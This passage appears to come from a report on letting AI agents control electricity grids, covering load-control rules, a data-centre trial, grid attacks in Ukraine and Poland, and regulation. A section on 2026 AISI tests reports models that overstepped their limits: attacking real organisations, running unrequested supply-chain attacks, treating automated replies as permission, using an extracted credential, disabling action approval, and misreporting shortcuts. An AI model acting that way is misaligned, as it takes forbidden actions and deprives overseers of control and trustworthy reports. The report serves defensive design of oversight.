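Weitzel and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the devices connect to the control box through a relay, an electrical contact that carries no identifying information. The other third use EEBUS, a digital protocol in which both ends authenticate each other after an initial pairing.

These checks verify which organisation sent a command, but not whether the street was overloaded. Only the first two programs have that information. If an AI agent took over the first step, the second program would approve or block its selections, and it would need its own copy of the measurements to detect a mistaken one.

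### How much of this works in 2026

In February 2025, the engineering association VDE announced in *Around 900 grid operators, one common basis* that control based on live measurements could start that year. A year later, Weitzel and colleagues reported that Schleswig-Holstein Netz had only recently begun to control individual devices in a pilot project.

The company's measurements were also incomplete. Over a year, smart meters that sent data over the mobile network delivered 87.5% of their minute-by-minute readings, and those that used the power line delivered 78.3%. For 3.7% of the time, none of the roughly 300 meters delivered any readings, sometimes for hours. Because the meters were in different places, the researchers attribute these simultaneous gaps to the central systems that all the meters share.

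A state estimate that needs many meters at once can often be unavailable, even if each meter usually works. In one of the researchers' examples, a local network with 80 connections needs readings from 12 of them, but all 12 meters and the central systems work at the same moment only 29.9% of the time. The company expects about 40 overloaded hours a year in such a network, so it would miss around 28 of them. With 15 meters, any 12 of which are enough, the same figures imply that the estimate would be available about 91% of the time, if the meters fail independently.

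Commands can also fail on the way to the devices. Multiplying the availabilities that Weitzel and colleagues give for each link shows that a command would take effect at about 81% of directly connected devices and 69% of those behind a home energy manager. Several of the availabilities are estimates, since there is hardly any experience yet. At 81%, a company that needs 100 kW of relief has to request about 123 kW. If too few devices respond, the fuses in the local substation may blow and cut off the whole street.

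Elsewhere the equipment is often missing. According to pv magazine's *Beim Dimmen nur starre Leistungsgrenzen* (2026), the roll-out of control boxes has not properly begun. Ben (2026) reports in *Smart Meter*, on the news site ifun.de, that the regulator opened 77 proceedings against companies that had neglected their duty to install smart meters. The regulator also announced in *Proceedings over failure to implement network tariff reductions for electric vehicles* (2026) that it had threatened two grid companies with fines for not introducing the lower charges properly, and had given them until 30 September to comply. The rules are a good model of how to limit write access, but nearly three years after they took effect, there is very little evidence of how the limits perform.

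### The Phoenix trial

Emerald AI, a US company, sells software that adjusts a data centre's consumption to the needs of the grid. It tested the software with Oracle, EPRI, the chip maker NVIDIA and the utility Salt River Project. Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues (2025), who all work for Emerald AI or its partners, describe the results in *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets*.

The trial used a cluster of 256 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most AI models) in an Oracle data centre. On 1 and 3 May 2025, Emerald AI's software reduced the cluster's power by 25% for three hours during peak demand. The ramp down and the return each took 15 minutes. The local utilities set these requirements but did not operate the cluster. The software received grid data from a forecasting company and selected which jobs to slow.

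The researchers sorted the jobs into four tiers by how much average speed each could lose over three to six hours:

- Flex 0: nothing
- Flex 1: up to 10%
- Flex 2: up to 25%
- Flex 3: up to 50%

Training runs were mostly in Flex 3, while many jobs that answered users' requests were in Flex 0. The software could cap the power of the chips, give a job fewer chips or pause it after saving its progress. A trained model predicted how each measure would affect power and speed, and its power predictions were typically off by about 4.5%. One set of rules slowed the most flexible jobs first, so that fewer jobs were affected. Another spread the slowdown across jobs in proportion to what their tiers allowed.

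In 33 experiments with 212 jobs, the software met every power target and kept every job within its limit. The limit for a Flex 3 job allowed it to lose up to three hours' worth of work in a six-hour experiment. No customer lost any work, because the researchers had assembled the jobs from public models and datasets. They had also measured each job's behaviour in advance, which is harder when customers start unfamiliar jobs at short notice.

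The GPUs could draw only about 100 kW in total, at 400 watts per chip, so the reduction was at most 26 kW, about as much as cutting four German car chargers to their minimum. The researchers measured power at the GPUs, not at the building's meter, so the results do not show how far the data centre's total demand fell. The possible reduction also depends on the mix of jobs. Flex 0 jobs occupied between 0% and 44% of the servers, depending on the test. A data centre that mostly answers live requests could cut its demand by much less.

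The trial was voluntary and the researchers report no payment for the reduction, but they suggest that flexible data centres could receive faster grid connections or lower tariffs. A contract on those terms would differ from the German arrangement in several ways:

| | Germany | Phoenix |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Law and the regulator's rules | Agreement among the partners |
| What triggers a reduction | A state estimate that shows danger | Expected peak demand |
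| Who chooses what to slow | The grid company, or the home energy manager within a total | Software on the data centre's side |
| Customer's protection | A minimum power | A maximum slowdown for each job |
| Can the customer refuse? | Not for a new device that the rules cover | Yes, by placing a job in Flex 0 |
| Record | Monthly publication by postcode | A research paper |

The Phoenix arrangement gives the utility no write access. The utility can ask for 25% less power, and the customer's software decides how to make the cut. Germany's home energy managers come close to this, since the grid company sets only a total. If the utility uses an AI agent, requesting a cut is safer than direct control because the agent never needs an account on the customer's equipment. However, the customer may not deliver the cut, so the utility needs a reserve or a penalty in the contract.

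Larger projects have followed. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review, lists a UK trial that National Grid called successful in March 2026, a pilot of two-way communication with the utility Silicon Valley Power, and a project in Manassas, Virginia. Emerald AI and NVIDIA are partners in both American projects, so they will not provide fully independent evidence. The review also cites Google's announcement of signed agreements for 1 GW of flexible data-centre demand, nearly 40,000 times the reduction in Phoenix.

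### Why a wrong command does limited harm

The German control box and the Phoenix software change only how much electricity a customer's device uses, which limits the harm an agent can do through them. If the agent reduces the wrong charger or pauses the wrong computing job, a car charges more slowly or a result arrives late. An agent that operates breakers, for example to move load between feeders, can cut off a hospital or energise a line while a crew is working on it.

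In Germany, how far a command can reduce a customer's load depends partly on the equipment. A relay can only switch a device to the reduced level that the installer has set, so a faulty command cannot push it lower. A digital command specifies a number of kilowatts, and if an agent sent zero instead of the legal minimum of 4.2, the customer would keep that minimum only if the control box or the device rejected the command. In freezing weather, losing power to a heat pump could become a problem within hours.

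### When thousands of devices respond at once

Suppose a grid company reduces 10,000 car chargers from 11 kW to 4.2 kW. Each charger running at full power then draws 6.8 kW less, so the maximum reduction is 68 MW. If only 6,000 are running at full power and the rest are idle, the reduction is about 41 MW.

If the company later lifts the limit on all the chargers in the same second, demand can rise by more than it fell, because more drivers have come home and plugged in during the reduction, and cars that would have finished are still charging. If 9,000 chargers are running by then, lifting the limit adds 61 MW and brings their total demand to 99 MW, compared with 66 MW before the cut.

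The wider grid can absorb this. Continental Europe keeps enough fast reserve to cover a sudden imbalance of 3,000 MW, which is about what 440,000 such chargers would cause by going from 4.2 kW to 11 kW at once. The local network is much more vulnerable. A transformer rated at 630 kW might supply 60 of the chargers, plus 200 kW of other household demand. With all 60 chargers limited to 4.2 kW, it carries 452 kW. If they all return to 11 kW at once, it carries 860 kW, 37% above its rating. The next state estimate shows an overload, the company reduces the chargers again, and the cycle repeats every few minutes. Raising the limit only to 7 kW would bring the load to 620 kW and avoid the overload.

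For this reason, the German rules require companies to restore power in steps. The rules don't specify the steps, but the regulator ordered the grid companies to develop common recommendations. In the large example, restoring 1,000 chargers every two minutes would limit each jump to 6.8 MW and leave time to check the measurements in between. The Phoenix utilities reduced the same risk with the 15-minute ramp and by requiring the cluster to stay below its earlier consumption after the event. The trial used only one cluster, so it could not test what happens when many data centres return together. Colangelo and colleagues acknowledge that this will take larger trials.

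A sudden drop in demand can also cause trouble, because generation then exceeds consumption and voltage rises. In July 2024, about 1,500 MW of data-centre load in the eastern United States left the grid within seconds of a line fault, when the sites switched to their backup supplies. NERC found that grid operators had to act to bring the voltage back down. No utility had asked for this reduction, but software that reacts to a shared signal could cause a similar one. Prices can also make many devices act at once. If a low network charge starts at 10 p.m. for a whole city, thousands of cars may begin charging then without any command from the grid company.

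A limit on each device does not prevent this, since every charger in the example stays within its permitted range. The company also needs a limit on how many megawatts an agent may change per minute across all devices. The gate has to enforce this limit, because separate agents may not have information about each other's commands. If several grid companies send commands through the same platform, the platform needs such a limit too. A random delay of a few minutes in each charger would also help by spreading out the return of load, even if the central software released every device at once.

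## Misused access in Ukraine, in Poland and by AI agents

Certificates and access tokens identify who sent a command, but they do not show whether the sender should have sent it. In Ukraine in 2015 and Poland in 2025, intruders logged in with accounts that the companies' equipment accepted. In 2026, AI agents under test used access that their testers had given them for a different task. These cases also show that access can be hard to withdraw once someone is misusing it.

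### Ukraine, December 2015

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, intruders attacked three Ukrainian distribution companies within 30 minutes of each other and cut off about 225,000 customers. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, reports that several people outside the companies opened the breakers, using either the companies' existing remote-access tools or the control system's own software over a remote connection. The companies believe the intruders had obtained valid logins beforehand. In 2021, the US government attributed the attack to the Russian state.

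*Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by NERC's information-sharing centre (E-ISAC) and the security training institute SANS, explains that the logins mattered so much because the intruders opened the breakers through the same kind of screens that the operators used. The three companies used different control systems, and the intruders did not exploit a flaw in any of them. The malware found on the companies' computers could not have caused the outage by itself, although early reports blamed it.

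The intruders also made recovery harder by locking operators out of their workstations and erasing computers. They disabled the devices that carry commands into the substations, so operators could not have closed a breaker remotely even with a working screen. They also scheduled backup power supplies to switch off and flooded at least one call centre with calls. The companies switched to manual operation and restored power within hours, but two months later they were still running their networks with constraints.

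E-ISAC and SANS put the number of affected substations at 27 or more. That figure is too low, because their own summary lists 30 at one company, Kyivoblenergo, where the outage lasted three hours. CISA's team relied on interviews and could not examine the technical evidence independently. SANS staff saw some of that evidence, but no recordings of network traffic existed.

### Which control would have shortened the outage

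Separate approval would have helped only if it came from outside the operator's workstation. E-ISAC and SANS suggest that the control software ask the operator to confirm each command, but an intruder who controls the workstation can confirm it too. They also recommend dividing control of the grid into areas of responsibility, which would have forced the intruders to take over more workstations. The intruders had probably been in the companies' networks for over six months, so they might well have managed that.

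Cutting off the remote sessions would have helped more, if done in the first minutes. CISA advises operators to control remote access and limit its duration. E-ISAC and SANS add that sessions should end automatically after a set period and that staff should also be able to disconnect them by hand. Disconnection does not close a breaker already open, but it reduces the number of substations crews have to visit.

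Suppose a company has 10 crews, and each visit takes 50 minutes including travel. If the intruders open breakers at 30 substations, the crews need 150 minutes to visit them all. If the company cuts the connection after 10 substations, the crews need only 50 minutes. A very early cut might also have saved the devices that carry commands, and operators could then have closed the breakers from the control room.

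Stationing staff at the substations would have been the most reliable remedy, because they could have closed the breakers without using the damaged equipment. By setting the control switch to local, they could also have stopped the intruders from opening the breakers again. But staffing one site around the clock takes about five employees, so 30 substations would need 150, which few companies would pay for. Crews on call who practise manual switching are a cheaper substitute.

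### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, in snow and low temperatures, intruders attacked at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a heat and power plant that supplies nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published a month later by CERT Polska, a national computer emergency team, described the same weaknesses at many of the farms. The device protecting each farm's network accepted logins from the internet with only a password. Companies in the industry often use the same accounts and passwords at several sites, so one stolen password may have given the intruders access to many farms.

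Many of the controllers behind these devices still had their factory passwords, which the intruders used to damage the software until the controllers stopped working. At some farms, the local operating computer had a different password. The intruders tried to log in, failed, and left the computer undamaged. Some controllers could check that new software was genuine, but no farm had turned this feature on.

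The distribution companies lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely. The farms kept generating, apparently because the turbines and solar panels could run without the damaged controllers, which handled communication and supervision. CERT Polska believes that the intruders had enough access to interrupt generation, but adds that even the loss of all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time.

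A minister said the attacks came "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*. CERT Polska's findings on the farms do not support this. The large heat plant has about as many customers, so the minister may have been thinking of the heat supply.

An AI agent that relied on these farms to relieve an overloaded line could no longer have reduced their output or seen how much they were producing. The gate should therefore treat a missing confirmation as a failed command, and someone needs a way to reach the farms' staff by phone.

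At the large heat plant, the intruders used highly privileged accounts to start data-erasing software on more than 100 machines. Security software stopped the program when it began to alter decoy files set up to trigger an alarm. Checking the logins would not have helped, because the accounts were valid. Like the security software, a gate that checks what a command would do doesn't depend on who sends it.

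### A second heat plant

The intruders also attacked a smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. This attack became public only in August 2026, in CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*. The intruders reached the plant from one of the wind farms, through a private mobile network that the distribution company used to communicate with remote sites. Any device on this network could contact any other, and the plant's device still had its factory password.

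After 11 days of preparation, the intruders stopped the controllers of a steam turbine and a water treatment system and locked the staff out with new passwords. Contractors were working at the plant, so the staff assumed one of them had made a mistake. At about 7:30 a.m., the staff started resetting the controllers and reloading the control programs from backups. The heat supply never failed. However, the intruders remained in the network until about 10:10 and could have interfered with the repairs.

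The staff did not know about the access, so they could not withdraw it. Even if they had suspected an intruder and disabled employees' accounts, the distribution company's connection would have stayed open. Unplugging every outside connection before the repair would have closed it, with little disruption if the plant could run on its own for a few hours. A wrong command from an AI agent could easily look like a contractor's mistake too, so a company should suspend the agent's access after any unexplained switching operation, without waiting to learn the cause.

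### AI agents outside their authorised scope

The intruders in Ukraine and Poland meant to cause harm, but an AI agent can exceed its authority without an intruder. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests AI models, discovered this in July 2026. It ran seven models 122 times on simulated networks, giving each agent a security challenge to solve. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that in 10 of the runs, agents acted against real people and organisations on the internet. Most of these actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and some from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

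OpenAI says the instructions named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope. AISI told OpenAI about the events on 3 August, nine days after the evaluation started. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyber attacks, so the agents did not have to escape from anything. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found the outcome "entirely unsurprising" for that reason.

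On 28 September, AISI published a further test, this time in a simulation with no live targets, and again with the safeguards off. It measured how often models carried out a supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that others install) without being asked to. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

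After AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked other systems. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it wrote in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

However, according to OpenAI's documentation for Astra, the model's behaviour raised about half as many serious flags as Sol's in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from the company's internal use of its coding agent.

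| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AISI: runs with an unrequested supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI: serious flags in 54,218 simulated tasks | 73 | 34 |
| AISI: break into a hardened network, as instructed | No run succeeded | Every completed run succeeded |

The results are compatible, because a model can behave better in ordinary office work and worse in a scenario that invites an attack. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that AISI gave Astra a summary of earlier failed attempts before it proposed the attack, so the 29.2% is not a rate for everyday use. Astra may also have behaved differently because it detected that the environment was simulated.

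OpenAI raised 34 flags, about one for every 1,600 tasks. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Astra extracted a service credential in one flagged case and used it to read staff messages. In another, it turned off approval for individual actions and then scheduled an automation.

In late September, OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing a Wall Street Journal report, said OpenAI did so because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In November, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which the company says has stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

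The table's last row comes from a December test of ability, in which AISI told the models to break into the simulated network of a fictional research company. AISI had not planted a way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives median times of 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. No human defenders were watching, and a configuration error gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

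### What this means for a narrowly connected grid agent

The agents in these tests had general computing tools and a wide network to explore. A grid agent might run on a server whose only outgoing connection leads to a gate that accepts 12 listed switching actions. That agent could not create false identities or contact a software developer, so the 29.2% figure is of almost no use for estimating how often it would misbehave. None of the 2026 incidents that Help Net Security lists involved a power utility. They affected a software platform, three other organisations and an Australian health statistics portal.

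The December test is a reason not to rely on software settings alone to keep an agent's connection narrow. The models found routes that the network's designers had not planned, and a grid agent on a shared network might do the same. The agent's server should have no route to other systems and hold only its own credentials. A utility that uses no agent could still be harmed if its control software included code that an agent elsewhere had altered.

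The tests suggest that even a well-confined agent may sometimes ignore its instructions. If the company tells it to open only three breakers but its account covers 10, it may open a fourth. The account's rights and the gate's list therefore have to match the instructions.

If the agent asks to open a fourth breaker and gets an automatic reply telling it to use its judgement, the gate should keep blocking the command until an authorised person sends an approval that names the breaker and expires after a few minutes. The agent should not be able to issue that approval or decide whether a message counts as one.

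An agent's own account of its actions is poor evidence, and records from the gate and the substation are more dependable. AISI found that every model it had tested for cheating tried to take forbidden shortcuts, and that models did not reliably admit it when asked.

### Withdrawing access without the control room's computers

The usual way to withdraw an agent's access is to disable its account, which works if the agent has made a mistake and nothing else is wrong. In Ukraine, the operators were locked out of the computers they would have used to disable an account, and the intruders also had valid accounts. CISA therefore advises companies to assume in their planning that the control system is "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process".

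| Way to withdraw access | What must still work | What else it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Disable the agent's account | The energy management system and the account server | Nothing |
| Cut the agent's command link with a hardware switch | The switch | Nothing |
| Disconnect the control centre from the substations | Staff who can reach the equipment | The operators' own remote control and readings |
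| Set each substation to local | Crews on site, and telephone or radio | All remote commands to that substation |

The hardware switch is the best first step for cutting off an agent. It can be a key switch on the operator's desk that cuts power to the network device between the gate and the energy management system. An operator can turn it in a few seconds without logging in, and it works even if someone has taken over the agent's server or the gate. The network device has to be on the agent's only path to the system, or the agent may continue by another route.

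An AI agent should receive measurements and send commands over separate connections. CISA recommends one-way hardware links for monitoring-only access, because read-only software settings can fail. If measurements arrive over such a link, the agent can keep analysing the network after the operator cuts its command link. Staff are then more likely to cut the command link when in doubt, because they lose less by doing so.

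Cutting the link does not cancel commands that the agent has already sent. The intruders in Ukraine had scheduled the backup supplies to switch off later, which would have happened even if someone had ended the remote sessions. If an agent can queue switching operations for later, its access is fully withdrawn only once the queue is empty. It is simpler to forbid the agent to schedule anything and to have the gate discard commands that are more than a few seconds old.

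The hardware switch does not help if an intruder controls the energy management system. The company then has to disconnect the control centre from the substations and operate manually. E-ISAC and SANS recommend designing the network so that staff can block commands from untrusted machines, and rehearsing the disconnection. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports similar advice from the National Cyber Security Centre that organisations should be able to isolate compromised systems while critical services continue.

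Once the control centre is disconnected, the operators' screens stop updating, and they may have shown false breaker positions even before that. Crews therefore have to read the positions at the equipment and report them by telephone or radio, using a system whose backup power does not depend on the control network. The rehearsal should include these reports, because a company may find that its telephones and control computers share one power supply.

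Before reconnecting the agent, the company should reload the agent's software from a copy that predates the incident, replace its credentials and find out which commands it sent. In the smaller Polish plant, the factory resets that shortened the outage also erased the controllers' logs, and Siemens confirmed that the logs could not be recovered. The gate should therefore copy each command, as the agent sends it, to a separate machine that neither the agent nor the control room can alter.

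## Rules and guidance written for AI in critical infrastructure

NERC wrote the CIP standards for people and devices, and it designed the approval process for remedial action schemes around fixed logic. Public bodies have since published texts that deal with AI directly. The most detailed advice is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), issued jointly by nine agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. NERC had already published a white paper on AI in real-time operations in November 2024. The relevant European Union laws are the AI Act of 2024 and a cybersecurity code for the electricity sector.

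| Text | Whom it concerns | Legal force | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance | Owners and operators of critical infrastructure | None | Published December 2025 |
| NERC white paper | North American grid operators | None | Published November 2024 |
| EU AI Act | Suppliers and users of AI systems in the EU | Binding, with fines | High-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 |
| EU electricity cybersecurity code | Companies that authorities identify as important to cross-border electricity flows | Binding | In force since June 2024, with duties phased in |

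### What the nine agencies advise

The joint guidance covers machine learning, language models and AI agents in operational technology (OT), the computers that monitor or control physical equipment. Its central advice on write access is to "limit active control of OT infrastructure by AI without a human in the loop". This is weaker than a ban, and the agencies do not list any equipment that AI should never operate alone. NSA (2025), one of the nine agencies, asked in its announcement that a person be involved in "critical decisions", which leaves each company to decide what is critical.

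The agencies are most cautious about AI that acts directly on equipment, because a problem can grow before operators notice it. For AI that changes control logic, they suggest using thresholds or a second sensor to determine when a person steps in. A company could apply the same idea to switching, for example by letting an agent move up to 2 MW between feeders by itself but making it wait for an operator above that amount or when two current measurements disagree.

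Most of the other advice is easy to apply to an agent that operates breakers, but each item leaves a decision to the company:

| Advice | Applied to a switching agent | What the company must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Push data out of the control network instead of giving AI standing access to it | The agent works from copies of the measurements on a separate server | How commands get back in |
| Log inputs and outputs, under an identity distinct from people and ordinary machines | The record of each command includes the measurements behind it and names the agent | How long to keep the record |
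| Set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems | A fixed restoration program takes over when too many of the agent's proposals fail their checks | How many failures are too many |
| Test outside production first | Simulated devices, then real controllers on a test bench | How many tests are enough |
| Keep control over vendors' AI features | The contract lets the operator turn them off | How quickly they must stop |

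The first item is the hardest to reconcile with write access. If data only leaves the control network, an AI system outside it can give advice but cannot open a breaker. This problem does not arise in the example CISA and its partners use to illustrate their advice on monitoring, a predictive maintenance system with read-only access. A company that wants the agent to act has to add a path for commands to enter. It can keep this path narrow by sending measurements out over a one-way link and accepting commands only through the gate, over a connection that opens for a single command and then closes.

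The logging advice fills a gap in the CIP standards, which do not require a record of the measurements behind each command. The agencies also go beyond those standards by advising that vendors disclose which AI features a product contains and where its models run, and warn customers if they find signs that the AI can take inappropriate action. Without such a warning, a grid company may learn of a fault in its agent's model only after the fault has caused a mistake on its own network.

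The agencies recommend continuously refining models with new operational data, but they also want companies to test a system thoroughly before it enters production. These recommendations conflict because each refinement produces an untested model. For an agent with write access, it is safer to collect the new data, retrain at fixed intervals and repeat the full tests each time, even though the agent will be slightly out of date between retrainings.

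### Language models and safety decisions

The guidance's strongest statement is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. The agencies explain that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can fabricate plausible but false information. They place language models mainly in business networks and expect simpler predictive models in the layers closer to the equipment. Their examples for those layers include controllers that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state.

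Whether this rules out a switching agent built on a language model depends on what counts as a safety decision. The guidance uses "safety" only for physical harm to people or property. Moving 2 MW between two healthy feeders to save energy is probably not a safety decision if interlocks, tags and the gate all work without the agent. Deciding that a crew has left a line and that the agent may re-energise it is certainly a safety decision. A company could use a language model for the first task and still follow the guidance, provided the agent has no part in the second. Restoring supply after a fault lies between the two, because the agent has to judge which section is damaged.

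The agencies report no tests of language models on grid equipment, so their statement is expert judgement. Newer models may fabricate less, but the guidance gives no error rate that would change the advice.

### Failing safely

Under the guidance's section on failsafes, AI systems should "fail gracefully without disrupting critical operations". Companies should update their existing safety and incident procedures to include the ways the AI can fail and instructions for bypassing or replacing it. They should also plan separately for an attack on the AI and for a failure with no attacker.

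Stopping an agent does not always leave the grid in a safe state. To move load without an interruption, an agent may close the tie switch between two feeders and then open a switch on the old supply path. If an operator stops it between the two steps, the feeders stay connected in parallel. A fault on one can then cut off both, and the fault current may exceed what the equipment can interrupt. The company therefore has to decide in advance whether to finish or undo an interrupted transfer, and whether the gate or the operator will do it. Neither procedure should need the agent's help.

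### What the guidance leaves open

The guidance sets no maximum duration for an AI system's access, names no outside body to approve it and gives no deadline for withdrawing it. Existing rules for other kinds of access are more specific, giving a reliability coordinator four months to review a remedial action scheme and a company 24 hours to end a dismissed employee's remote access. The agencies recommend regular audits and reviews but do not specify how often, so a company that reviewed its agent every three years could claim to follow that advice.

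Part of the explanation may be that the guidance covers every kind of critical infrastructure, from dams to traffic signals, and a deadline that suits one could be useless for another. The named contributors were the oil company BP and five technology companies, most of them in network security. Unnamed Australian infrastructure organisations also contributed. This mix of contributors may be why the text is more precise about data flows than about the physical consequences of a command.

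Following the guidance is voluntary, according to its disclaimer. But after an accident, a regulator or court may ask why a company ignored published advice from its own government. A company that gives an agent write access would do well to record which recommendations it did not follow and why.

### NERC's white paper

NERC's white paper covers operators' attention, their trust in AI tools and their accountability for the outcome. These subjects help in judging whether a certified operator actually supervises an agent, which the CIP and certification standards do not test.

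An AI agent can use up much of an operator's limited attention. CISA and its partners warn that false alarms from AI distract operators and can lead to further human error. Operators may also override a sound agent during an emergency if they distrust it, or stop looking at the measurements if they trust it too much. Accountability is a problem when an operator is responsible for commands that came too fast to check. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they take the blame for a system they barely controlled.

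Grid operators' publications mostly describe a more modest use of AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, describes real-time decision support that gives staff "insights and recommendations". A person still has to carry out each recommendation, which gives them a reason to read it. Giving an agent write access removes that step unless the company deliberately restores it.

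### When EU law treats a grid system as high-risk

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Point 2 of its Annex III includes AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of electricity supply. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) says the new date for systems listed in Annex III is 2 December 2027, and that not every AI system in a listed sector is high-risk.

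The Omnibus also changed the definition of a safety component in Article 3(14). A component still qualifies if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure endangers the health and safety of persons or property, but the definition now specifies that a safety function means an intended purpose of preventing or mitigating such risks. In Article 6, a new paragraph 1a excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as automation, performance optimisation and service efficiency, unless their failure would endanger health and safety, in which case new paragraph 1b includes them.

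Applied to systems that a grid company might use, the definition gives these results:

| System | Purpose | If it fails | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that moves load between feeders | Restore supply and relieve overloads | It could energise a line that a crew is repairing | High-risk |
| Forecaster of the next day's demand | Plan purchases and reserves | The company buys too much or too little, and operators correct the difference | Not high-risk |
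| Agent that selects German car chargers to reduce | Prevent overloads in the local network | Fuses may blow and a street may lose power | Uncertain |
| Gate that uses a learned model to block harmful commands | Prevent harm | A harmful command may reach a breaker | High-risk |

The supplier of a switching agent could argue that its product only automates work that dispatchers already do. Recital 55 of the AI Act also describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure directly but are not needed for it to function, such as systems that monitor water pressure. The supplier could therefore argue that an agent that operates the grid is not a safety component. The argument is weak, because a recital only helps to interpret the law, and paragraph 1b concerns the consequences of failure. The supplier would have a better case if crew protection worked independently of the agent,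 since a malfunction would then be less likely to hurt anyone.

The forecasting model's classification can change with its use. If its output automatically determines how much load to disconnect, a bad forecast could cut power to people who rely on electric medical equipment. The company should therefore classify each use of a model separately.

A gate with a learned model is the clearest case in the table because its only purpose is to prevent harm. A gate that only follows rules written by engineers would normally fall outside the AI Act, as would a conventional restoration program. This gives companies a legal reason, as well as technical ones, to keep AI out of the gate.

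Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component* lists 2 August 2028 as the start date for paragraph 1a and related provisions. If that is correct, the high-risk duties for electricity supply will take effect eight months before the express exclusion. The gap should make little difference to a switching agent, because the exclusion would hardly cover it.

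### Duties for a high-risk system

The AI Act divides duties between the provider, who develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer, who uses it. A grid company that buys a finished switching agent is normally only the deployer. If it builds an agent on a general-purpose model and puts it into service under its own name, it is both provider and deployer.

The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage risk throughout the system's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, reduce them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the system against measures and probability thresholds set beforehand. The Act does not specify the thresholds, but one for a switching agent might be no more than one harmful proposal in 10,000 simulated faults. The provider of a grid system may assess its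 own compliance, because the requirement for an outside assessor currently applies only to the biometric systems listed in Annex III. A remedial action scheme in North America gets a stricter outside review than a high-risk grid agent would in Europe.

The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These records must help identify risks and significant changes, but the Act specifies their minimum contents in detail only for certain biometric systems. The deployer must keep the logs it controls for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is rather short for a grid company. FERC and NERC took more than seven months to publish their inquiry into the 2011 blackout, so a company that deleted its logs after six months could have lost evidence before the investigators finished.

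Human oversight, under Article 14, must match the risk and the system's degree of autonomy. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand the system's limits and notice unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- disregard, override or reverse what the system does;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

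Article 14 does not require a person to approve each command. A company could let an agent switch feeders on its own if a competent operator watches it and can intervene in time. The Act also sets no maximum time for the stop function to take effect. A function that took 10 minutes would satisfy the wording but might not provide effective oversight of a system that acts every few seconds.

The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and monitor the system. If it has reason to believe that the system presents a risk to health or safety even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. This duty to suspend use is the closest the Act comes to requiring a deployer to revoke access. It depends on the deployer recognising the risk, so the deployer should specify in advance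 which events trigger a suspension, such as a command that the agent's instructions did not allow.

Providers must also report serious incidents. They must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of becoming aware of it. A wrong switching command that causes a three-hour outage may not count as a serious incident, because the company can reverse the outage. A death or serious injury would count, but providers would have longer to report it. A large company that breaches the main duties for high-risk systems can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

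Whether a company can meet these duties will depend on its contract with the model's supplier. Under the amended Article 25, a supplier whose model goes into a high-risk system must agree in writing what information, technical access and help it will provide. The European Union exempts free and open-source components from this duty, but the exemption expressly excludes general-purpose AI models. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers may therefore be entitled to an agreement, but a developer that publishes weights for anyone to download may have no staff to negotiate one.

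### Systems installed before December 2027

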